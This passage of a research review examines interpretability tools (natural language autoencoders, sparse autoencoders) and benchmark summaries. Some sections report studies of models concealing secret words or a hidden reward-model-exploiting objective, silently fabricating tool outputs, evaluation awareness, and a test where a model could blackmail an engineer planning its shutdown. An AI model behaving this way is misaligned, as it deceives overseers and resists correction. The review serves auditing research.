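A verbalizer could thus do well on this dataset by only recovering the prompt, if the activations contain enough of it. To check this, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages of text to reconstruct prompts from activations at layer 15. They gave the reconstructed prompts to an ordinary copy of Llama, which never received the activations. This copy averaged 64%, compared with 61% for LIT reading the same layer.

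Li and colleagues write that answers from reconstructed text were always better in this comparison, but in their results LIT did better on athletes' positions (68% to 58%) and sports (83% to 76%). LIT may have extracted information from the activations that the reconstructed text lacked. The 20-token limit could also explain the gap, because a model without LIT's training tends to give longer answers and may not reach the right word before the limit. The experiment shows that this dataset can't rule out that LIT works by recovering prompts, but it doesn't show that LIT does work that way.

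### Facts that only one model knows

A better test needs facts that the target model has learned and the verbalizer has not. Li and colleagues therefore invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned only the target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them. In one version of the dataset, the attributes matched the associations of each person's name. In a second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third they made up the attributes as well as the names. The table gives averages over the six attributes for Llama.

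| Facts the target learned | LIT | Patchscopes | Prompt text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the name's associations | 32.7% | 22.7% | 15.2% |
| Shuffled among the people | 3.5% | 11.8% | 1.2% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's accuracy fell sharply when the answer could no longer be guessed from a name. When the verbalizer read activations from a model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, evidently because it was guessing from the name. Most of Patchscopes' 11.8% accuracy came from sports and board games. Li and colleagues suspect that its many outputs in those categories sometimes included a common answer by chance.

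The opposite experiment gave the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The target's activations could not contain these facts, so a verbalizer that only reported activations would have scored zero. LIT averaged 27%, compared with 24% when both models had learned such facts, and Patchscopes averaged 37%, compared with 35%. The scores were about the same whether or not the target had learned the facts. Guessing probably accounts for part of these scores, since the dataset for the experiment with two trained models had at most ten possible answers for each attribute.

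The zeros in the table are harder to interpret, because they may reflect missing information as well as a poor verbalizer. A model can learn to answer questions about someone's favourite food without representing the food at every layer whenever the name appears. Even a probe trained directly on the target's activations averaged only 25% with ten or fewer possible answers, so the activations may have held little about these facts. The verbalizer would also have had to write made-up words that it had never seen.

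Li and colleagues studied only models with about 8 billion parameters, and neither of their methods is an NLA. They suggest that future tests use prompts to which the target and the verbalizer would respond differently.

### One prompt and three secret words

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a control of this kind on NLAs. They used three fine-tuned copies of each of the four open models with released NLAs. Each copy had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without writing it. They did not train the NLAs further, so the verbalizers had never encountered the fine-tuned copies.

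The verbalizers described every token in 384 transcripts, only three of which contained the secret word. For the control, Torrielli and colleagues looked only at the user's message and the formatting tokens around it, which were identical for the three copies of a model. The table shows how often the description of one of these tokens contained the copy's own secret word or one of the other two.

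| Model | Own word | Another copy's word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

One prompt was a request for the secret word as a one-word answer. At the same token of this prompt, the verbalizer for Gemma-3-12B produced text about moon trivia for one copy, word associations for "ship" for another, and vocabulary for snow and ice for the third.

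Prompt recovery cannot explain this difference. The three copies received the same prompt, and the same verbalizer described them all. Only the activations differed, because of the fine-tuning. The verbalizer always output its most probable next token, so identical activations would have produced identical texts. If the texts had depended only on the prompt and the verbalizer's training, "moon" would have appeared equally often for all three copies. Even for Qwen, where the contrast was weakest, about four in five of the texts that contained one of the three words contained the right one, compared with the one in three expected by chance.

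The word was often readable before the model began to reply. For Llama, it appeared in the texts for 21% of tokens in the user's message and 15% of tokens in the reply. The verbalizer therefore wasn't relying only on hints the model had already written.

This is strong evidence that an NLA can convey privileged information, but the test was favourable. Fine-tuning a model around a single word may make that word unusually prominent in its activations. The secret words were also ordinary ones that the verbalizers had already learned, unlike the made-up foods and countries that Li and colleagues used. The texts for most tokens did not include the word, and those that did could still be wrong about other things. For example, the text about "ship" described a word puzzle that was not in the prompt.

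Other results from Torrielli and colleagues fit prompt recovery equally well. In one dataset, an attacker had inserted instructions into data the model was supposed to process. Texts about an embedded instruction were 13 to 66 times as common inside the inserted passage as in the surrounding data, but the verbalizer could have recovered the instruction from the prompt. In another dataset, texts about deception were eight or nine times as common in lying replies as in honest ones. For Llama, however, 85.5% of tokens with such texts came from transcripts in which the system prompt told the model to lie. A verbalizer that had recovered this instruction could write about deception without detecting any in the model's state.

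### Subtracting the original model

Researchers can also remove much of the prompt by subtraction. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompt to a model and its fine-tuned version, and passed the difference between their activations to the verbalizer:

Δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original.

Anything that both versions represent identically cancels out. Some information about the prompt may remain, because fine-tuning can change how a model represents the prompt.

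The verbalizers had been trained on whole activations, so it was unclear whether they could read the difference between two. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tried them on word analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the most informative token, 80% to 87% of the texts contained the target word (here, "queen"), and almost none contained the subtracted word. The verbalizer might have reached "queen" by associating it with one of the added words, but among analogies where the third word's activation (here, that of "woman") never produced the target on its own, the combined vector still produced it in 77% to 82% of texts.

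The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, after scaling every activation to the same length:

activation shift = MSE(h_fine-tuned, h_original) / σ².

Here σ² is the average squared distance between the original model's activations on neutral prompts and their mean. A shift of 0 means fine-tuning changed nothing. Blasi Núñez and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a larger change than the typical difference between two neutral prompts. This threshold should be 2, because the squared distance between two independent activations averages 2σ².

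They applied the measure to 20 fine-tuned versions of each model, each with its own secret word. The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE when the original NLA described a fine-tuned version.

| Model | Shift, neutral prompts | Shift, prompts about the secret | FVE change, neutral | FVE change, secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
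| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

In most cases the original NLA still worked about as well as before. Llama had the largest shifts and the largest losses, but the size of the shift doesn't fully explain the losses. Gemma-3-27B lost little FVE at a shift of 0.516, and Llama lost more FVE than the other models for the same amount of shift. Heavier retraining can make an NLA useless. Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, differed so much from Qwen2.5-7B that the original NLA no longer gave usable reconstructions. Measuring the shift is a quick but rough check before reusing an NLA.

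Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked for the secret words using 20 ordinary requests, such as planning a birthday party. They sampled four texts for each difference and counted a success if any contained the word. For most of the fine-tuned versions, at least one token revealed the word. The best tokens usually came before the user's message, in the system prompt or the formatting. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at these tokens are the same whatever the user writes next. An auditor could therefore find the word without designing a special prompt or letting the model reply.

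Comparing the fine-tuned versions showed that some apparent successes were misleading. For Qwen, "book" appeared in 40% of the results for versions hiding a different word, and "song" was also common. An auditor who examined only the version hiding "book" would have thought the NLA had done very well.

NLAs did less well when the change was a general tendency. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested versions of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice about extreme sports. A language-model agent used each method's output to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and was graded from 1 to 5. The average grade was 2.67 with the NLA and 3.18 with an activation oracle, a verbalizer trained to answer questions. The Activation Difference Lens, which combines several ways of reading differences, did best at 3.55. An agent that could only prompt the models scored 1.80. The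 NLA's texts usually began by describing a format, such as a blog article, and mentioned the financial or medical subject only in passing. The agent took the repeated format as the main finding.

When Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the verbalizer further with a reward for naming the right secret word, the share of texts naming it rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for versions of Qwen kept out of the training. Wrong words mostly stayed below 2%, although "snow" reached 12.6% for one version. With a smaller reward, the verbalizer began to write about secrets and hints at almost every token, which the researchers interpret as describing a concealment game regardless of the input. Anyone using such an NLA to examine a single suspicious model would find apparent evidence of concealment almost everywhere.

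### Editing the text and steering the model

A verbalizer may report something that is really in the activation but has no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text and used the edit to change the model's state. This was how they changed the rhyme in the couplet about the carrot in about half of their attempts. They took the text written at the line break and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two vectors. The researchers then added the difference between these vectors, Δ, to the model's real activation h:

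h_new = h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

The number α sets the length of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. When α was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A push of this size is large, since an α of 0.5 turns the activation by about 27 degrees if the push is at right angles to it. The formula also discards the original length of Δ, so the experiment shows that the direction of the edit matters, but not that the edit at its original length would have changed the rhyme.

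Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited text. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may matter more at a different layer, be spread over several tokens, or be poorly reconstructed. Replacement may also have failed because it applies the edit only at its natural size, whereas steering can enlarge it.

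The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" in any context. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one.

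The NLA's text indicated that the model represented even numbers as earning a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in this text, averaged the resulting direction over five sampled texts, and added it at a single token in the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random direction added, and all its answers were still numbers. The edit changed only the description of the reward, so it probably affected how the model evaluated its options and not just which words it was likely to produce.

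How often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers depended heavily on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public API.

Steering also can't show that the original text was true. The reconstructor can represent the meaning of "penalty", so the new vector might push the model towards odd numbers even if the verbalizer's claim about the reward had no basis in the activation. To check this, someone could build a vector from a text written without access to the activation. If that vector steered the model equally well, the experiment would be evidence about the reconstructor, not the verbalizer's report.

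### Testing for evaluation awareness

Researchers particularly want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because a model that does may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. In one transcript, the model declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

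Such a claim can't be checked against a known answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions in three ways that should make the model more or less suspicious, and tested whether the NLA's texts changed accordingly. For each transcript, the NLA described 50 randomly chosen tokens from the model's responses, and an LLM judge flagged the transcript if at least one text indicated awareness of an evaluation.

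In ordinary use, the judge flagged 4% of transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code (2 of 50), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned in its responses that it might be in a test.

Next, the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. They found the steering direction by comparing activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested with those on a similar prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations where they steered both ways, the share of flagged transcripts rose and fell as expected.

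Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts from 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all 11, but several of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

Prompt recovery could still explain some of these results. The comparison with ordinary use and the rewriting both involve different prompts, so a verbalizer could mention a test because it detected a benchmark's format, even if the target model did not treat the prompt as a test. Some flagged texts refer to formats, such as a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). Steering is a better control because it keeps the original prompt fixed. But the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The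 verbalizer may therefore have detected the added vector, which may differ from a representation of being tested that the model forms on its own.

The flagged share also isn't an estimate of how strongly the model suspects a test. If each text had an independent probability p of indicating awareness, the judge would flag a transcript with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

About 5% of transcripts would be flagged if each text had a 0.1% chance of indicating awareness, and about 40% if the chance were 1%. A flagged share of 20% would mean that fewer than one text in 200 indicated awareness. Describing 100 tokens per transcript instead of 50 would raise that 20% to 36%, with no change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare evaluations or conditions.

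A low share isn't good evidence that the model is unaware, either. In the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. Even the texts for tokens right next to an open mention did not express awareness.

A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because the question might lead the model to draw conclusions it had not drawn while responding, and because a deceptive model might lie. They speculate that a verbalizer has less opportunity to add its own conclusions, since it receives only one activation. But they acknowledge that it could infer more than the activation contains, as the verbalizers that Li and colleagues tested evidently did.

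## Does a better reconstruction score make a summary more useful?

People summarise a model's internal state for purposes such as detecting a property, removing a piece of knowledge or finding out why the model misbehaves. If reconstruction scores are a good guide, summaries with higher scores should be more useful for these purposes. Researchers can check this on tasks where they know the right answer. Much of the evidence comes from SAEs, which exist in hundreds of versions with different designs and sizes.

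### Eight measures for 200 SAEs

In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight measures. Two familiar ones are loss recovered and how well a language model can predict where a feature fires from its description. The other six test whether single features or small groups of features correspond to separate concepts. One of these starts with a probe that should predict a person's profession but also relies on gender. The researchers delete a few features associated with gender and check whether the probe predicts profession better. Another changes feature strengths to make the model place Paris in Japan, then checks whether it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

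A third test looks for feature absorption. Since every pig is a mammal, an SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the "mammal" direction into its "pig" feature and leaving the "mammal" feature off for pigs. The reconstruction is just as good, but anyone who uses the "mammal" feature to find mammals will miss the pigs.

One design, the Matryoshka SAE, has to reconstruct the activation from its first few features, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. This encourages it to keep general concepts as separate features. It ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction with fewer than 100 active features, but it did best on five of the eight measures with 40 to 200 active features.

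Increasing the dictionary size from about 4,000 features to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and description scores, but it made most designs worse at keeping concepts apart, perhaps because larger dictionaries split one concept over many features. The Matryoshka SAEs mostly got better at keeping concepts apart as well.

Large differences in reconstruction sometimes did match differences in usefulness. The oldest design, which uses a simple activation function called ReLU, recovered the least loss and also did worse than every other design on four of the concept tests. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" may be slightly too strong, because ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active features were the best at capturing a concept in a single feature. The rankings also depend on the language model. The Matryoshka advantage on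 the profession test did not appear in Pythia-160M, which may represent such concepts too weakly for the test to work.

### SAEs and ordinary probes

Comparing SAEs with each other can't show whether researchers need an SAE at all. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page. The ordinary probes read the activation at the last token of each text, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes read the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one.

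Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes helps a researcher who already has five ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on fresh test data. They picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes. This can happen because each added method is another chance for a lucky validation score.

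They then made the training data worse, since an SAE's ready-made concepts should help most when that data is poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. None of these changes gave the SAE probes an advantage on average. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, such as by being in another language, ordinary logistic regression did better overall than the SAE probes.

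An SAE's code is computed from the activation, so by the data-processing inequality it can't contain more information about the answer than the activation does. It could only help a probe by making the answer easier to learn. SAEs with more active features gave better probes, so keeping more of the activation did help, but probes on the original activation were better still.

Classification may be the wrong test, though, because a probe needs someone to name the property and collect labelled examples, whereas an SAE might reveal a property nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out such uses. They cite Marks and colleagues, who used SAE features to find and remove bias in a classifier, and Smith and Brinkmann, who used them to identify misaligned features in a model of human preferences.

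Their own experiments also provide some support. On three tasks with shifted test data, they had a language model rank eight features by relevance from their descriptions. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the feature ranked last was about scientific equipment. Keeping only the top feature raised the score by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another, though the third task seemed to need all eight. However, when they used SAEs to look for misleading correlations and faulty datasets, simpler methods gave similar results. The case for SAEs as tools of discovery therefore needs evidence from discovery tasks on which simpler methods have also been properly tested.

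### Artificial activations with known features

Scores on real models also vary between training runs, and nobody knows which features a real model uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generated artificial activations in *SynthSAEBench*. Each activation is the sum of about 34 feature directions, drawn from 16,384 known ones in a space of only 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general feature is present. The researchers trained SAEs of five designs with 4,096 features each, matched every SAE feature to the true feature it most resembled, and scored how well the SAE feature detected its match.

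The Matryoshka SAEs again did best, with an F1 of about 0.88, despite explaining relatively little of the variance. Matching pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time, subtracting each from the activation before choosing the next. They explained the most variance but were poor at detecting the true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the likely reason by changing the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the true directions overlap more. This lowered the variance explained for the other designs but raised it for matching pursuit, even as its match to the true features got worse. When the directions overlap more, a wrong feature often overlaps with what is left to explain, and a flexible method can use it to reduce the error.

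When concepts occur together, an SAE can also lower its error by learning the wrong features. Suppose concept A occurs with strength 1 in 20% of activations, and concept B occurs with strength 1 in half of those and nowhere else. Their directions are at right angles, and the SAE has room for one feature of fixed strength. A feature that points along A misses B whenever B occurs, for an average squared error of 0.1. A feature that adds half of B to A is off by half of B whenever A occurs, for an average of 0.05. The second feature halves the error, but the amount of B it includes is always wrong, because B's true strength is either 0 or 1.

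Logistic regression probes trained on the same artificial activations reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison is uneven because the probes were trained with the correct labels, but it shows that the activations contained most of the information. The artificial data also favours SAEs, because every feature in it is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat it as a minimum standard. A design that fails on this data will probably fail on a real model, and even a successful one could still fail there. They also don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly those features overlap.

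### Three questions an auditor might ask

Bazzani and Mossing built the closest equivalent to these benchmarks for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), with three kinds of test for NLAs of Qwen3-8B.

The first concerns latent knowledge, which is information that a model has picked up but can't or won't state. Bazzani and Mossing used blog posts by writers in three age groups, book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by writers with nine native languages. They removed documents that gave away the age group, period or native language. The NLA described four to eight activations per document, and Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the answer from the descriptions. To check that the knowledge was latent, Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen the question in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions than when it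 read the document.

This is a good sign for auditors, who usually have the transcript already. But the extra accuracy may not all come from the activations. The verbalizer first learned from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, and could have become better than ordinary Qwen at describing a writer's period or background. Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate than Qwen when given only the documents, so the same test would show less benefit for a stronger model.

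The second test is whether a judge can tell from the NLA's text if a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. The hint counted as the cause if Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, and not if it gave the same wrong answer either way. The judge read the NLA's text for the last square and had to separate 438 cases of each kind. Anthropic's test with black squares is about a fact in the prompt, whereas this one is about what the model would have done under a different prompt.

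The third test concerns silent fabrication. Qwen had to look up a fact, a citation or a status with a broken tool, and Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases where it reliably made up a value without admitting it. The judge looked for signs in the NLA's text that Qwen represented the value as false, such as "mock license records". It found such signs in about 1% of transcripts without a fabrication. Results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

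### Better reconstructions and worse answers

Bazzani and Mossing tracked most of these tests, along with several simpler ones, over 500 steps of reinforcement learning and averaged the results over 12 training runs. Every tracked score improved greatly in the first 100 steps. After that, the scores diverged, although the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three explanations, each for a different set of tests.

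| Test | After step 100 | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a hint, author's age | No further gain | The activation lacks the information |
| Mathematics, historical period | Decline | Training doesn't reward the information enough |
| Secret words, added concepts | Improvement for most of training | The NLA is still learning to report the information |

The evidence for the first explanation is indirect. Neither more training nor changes to the NLA's design helped on these two tests. Other researchers had also found that NLAs did not help predict how a model would respond to edited prompts, which is close to what the hint test requires. Even Opus 4.8 was much less accurate on age than on period or native language, so the writing may contain few clues to age. But a verbalizer that can't read the information would produce the same flat scores.

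The second explanation is the most relevant to how useful reconstruction scores are. The text has at most 150 tokens, so mentioning an author's century leaves less room for words that do more to rebuild the vector. The text may still mention the century at step 100, but by step 500 a closer paraphrase of the last sentence may have replaced it. That would raise the score but make the text less useful for this question.

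Part of the decline in mathematics could come from the scoring. Qwen had to answer each problem without written working. The NLA succeeded if any of five sampled texts named a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. If each text independently has a 20% chance of doing so, at least one of the five will succeed 67% of the time. If further training made the five texts nearly identical, the score could fall towards 20% even though the average text was no worse. The judge checked only whether the technique was plausible, not whether Qwen had used it.

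Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a related pattern in Claude Opus 4.6. They fine-tuned copies of the verbalizer from four points in its training to answer questions about activations. Later copies did not consistently answer better, and the copy from before reinforcement learning sometimes did better than them. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%, so small differences between the copies mean little. The verbalizer's writing also got steadily worse during training, while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose.

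### Choosing layers and averaging over tokens

The choice of what to summarise can matter as much as how well the summary reconstructs it. Earlier layers had more reliably revealed both some secret words and the concepts added to the activations at layer 12, so Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that reads 28 layers at once but still reconstructs only layer 24. It did better on both tests and about as well or better on the rest. Requiring the NLA to reconstruct five layers instead of one brought no clear benefit.

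Adding a weighted average of all earlier activations improved results on historical period but made little difference elsewhere. The version that read the activations at 12 consecutive tokens also did better on historical period, but its texts contained verbatim quotations averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA.

To cover a transcript with fewer descriptions, Bazzani and Mossing also tried describing the average of several neighbouring activations. With 64-token windows, a 10,000-token transcript needs 157 descriptions instead of 10,000. Whether averaging hides a signal depends on how many tokens the signal covers.

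A simple model shows why. Suppose the unrelated content of each activation varies independently from token to token. Averaging over w tokens then shrinks that content by a factor of √w. A signal at only one token shrinks by w and becomes harder to see, while a signal at every token keeps its full size and stands out more. The table gives the strength of a signal relative to the unrelated content, scaled so that the value for a single token is 1.

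| Tokens in window | Signal at 1 token | Signal at 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 1 |

Texts mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else, and the NLA found the word less often with each increase in window size. Fabrication was about equally detectable at any token of the made-up value. Its detection improved as the window grew, then declined once the window was longer than the fabricated passage. Training the NLA partly on averaged activations made it better at finding both secret words and added concepts in wide windows.

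### Reading one token in twenty

An auditor can describe a few well-chosen tokens instead of averaging. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways of choosing them, using 4.7 million NLA texts that covered every token in four datasets. An audit of a transcript succeeded if at least one text the auditor read was about the threat in question, such as an inserted instruction or a secret word. The table shows how much of the success rate from reading every text remained when the auditor read only 5% of them.

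| Dataset | Tokens chosen by chat structure | Random tokens | Chat structure, three relevant texts required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted instructions (OpenPromptInjection) | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Hijacking attacks (Tensor Trust) | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Lying (Liars' Bench) | 81.3% | not given | not given |

The method in the second column uses only a token's position and the part of the conversation it belongs to, such as the user's message or the formatting before the reply. In 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and model, it ranked tokens better than the best of 13 signals from the model's computation. For three of the four models with secret words, the best single signal always ranked a token with massive activations first, and the text for that token was never relevant.

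Only two of the three high figures are useful evidence about the method. In the hijacking dataset, between 68% and 86% of all texts counted as relevant, partly because the prompt told the model to protect an access code, so random tokens did just as well. The method also had to learn from transcripts in which a judge had already labelled the text for every token, and each dataset puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation. An auditor who doesn't know what the threat is, or where it might be, has neither advantage. The transcripts were short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens, so 5% was about 4 to 13 texts. Requiring three relevant texts, as an auditor who trusts only recurring claims might, removed much of the benefit for inserted instructions and secret words (last column).

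### Finding a hidden objective

NLAs have helped with one real investigation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's texts mentioned the language long before the model used it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. Because these examples confirmed their suspicion, the finding did not depend on the accuracy of any single NLA text.

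They also ran a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden objective. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

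Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's text described this as a known bias of reward models. An SAE trained at the same layer did not reliably help agents, whether or not they had access to the training data. It had features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

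The NLA had a head start over the SAE. Neither was trained on the invented documents, but the NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held some knowledge of them. In an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents. The NLA's verbalizer might also have made the connection itself, from an activation that represented only chocolate, though the auditor would still have found the true cause.

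The NLA also raised agents' success rate when they could search all the training data, but made no difference when they could search only the pretraining data. The pretraining data contained the invented documents, and agents searching only that data usually found them almost immediately. The choice of layer also mattered, as an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model named specific biases but never mentioned reward models.

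The agents' second task was to list as many of the model's odd behaviours as they could. The NLA did not significantly improve their performance on this task. It mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already found to its cause.

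## How well does a short profile predict what a model will do?

People who choose, audit or regulate language models mostly work from summaries of behaviour, such as a benchmark score or a written profile. A summary's fidelity is how accurately a reader can use it to predict the model's answers to new prompts. Researchers can measure this without looking inside the model.

### What a score of 80 leaves open

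The shortest profile is a single score. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They may fail on the same 20 questions, or they may fail on entirely different ones, so that exactly one model is right on 40 questions. If each model's failures fell at random, exactly one would be right on about 32.

A score on a 100-question test has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits of information. A reader who learns that the score is 80 would need about 69 more bits to find out which 20 questions the model got wrong, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose them. Without other information, the reader's best prediction is that the model answers every question correctly. That prediction is right 80% of the time and never identifies a failure.

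Knowing how hard each question is can make a single score much more informative. If every model failed the hardest questions first, a score of 80 out of 100 would be enough to work out exactly which 20 questions a model failed. A single score therefore preserves more information when the same questions are hard for different models.

### Models and benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, assumes a common order of difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

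score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

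They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four in five model-benchmark pairs had no score. The message about each model is one number, and the decoder is the list of benchmark difficulties and slopes. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The predictions had an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The same scores were also used to estimate each model's capability, so predictions for a new benchmark would probably be worse. A harder test used time horizons, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

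Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose it for simplicity.

Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall index despite being very capable in its own field. It therefore publishes separate indices, on the same scale, for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model that scores 160 overall.

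### How much one dimension captures

To estimate how much a single number could preserve, researchers usually look for the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In the most recent large analysis, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), that combination accounted for 79.4% of the variance in 12 benchmarks on a July 2026 leaderboard, across 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives a similar share for an overlapping set of benchmarks, as does *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) for 950 more specific metrics. The share was much lower in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and lower still in *CogBattery* (2026), which tests models on cognitive tasks.

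| Source | Data | Variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | 14 models, 950 metrics | 80% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% |
| *CogBattery* | cognitive tasks | 39% |

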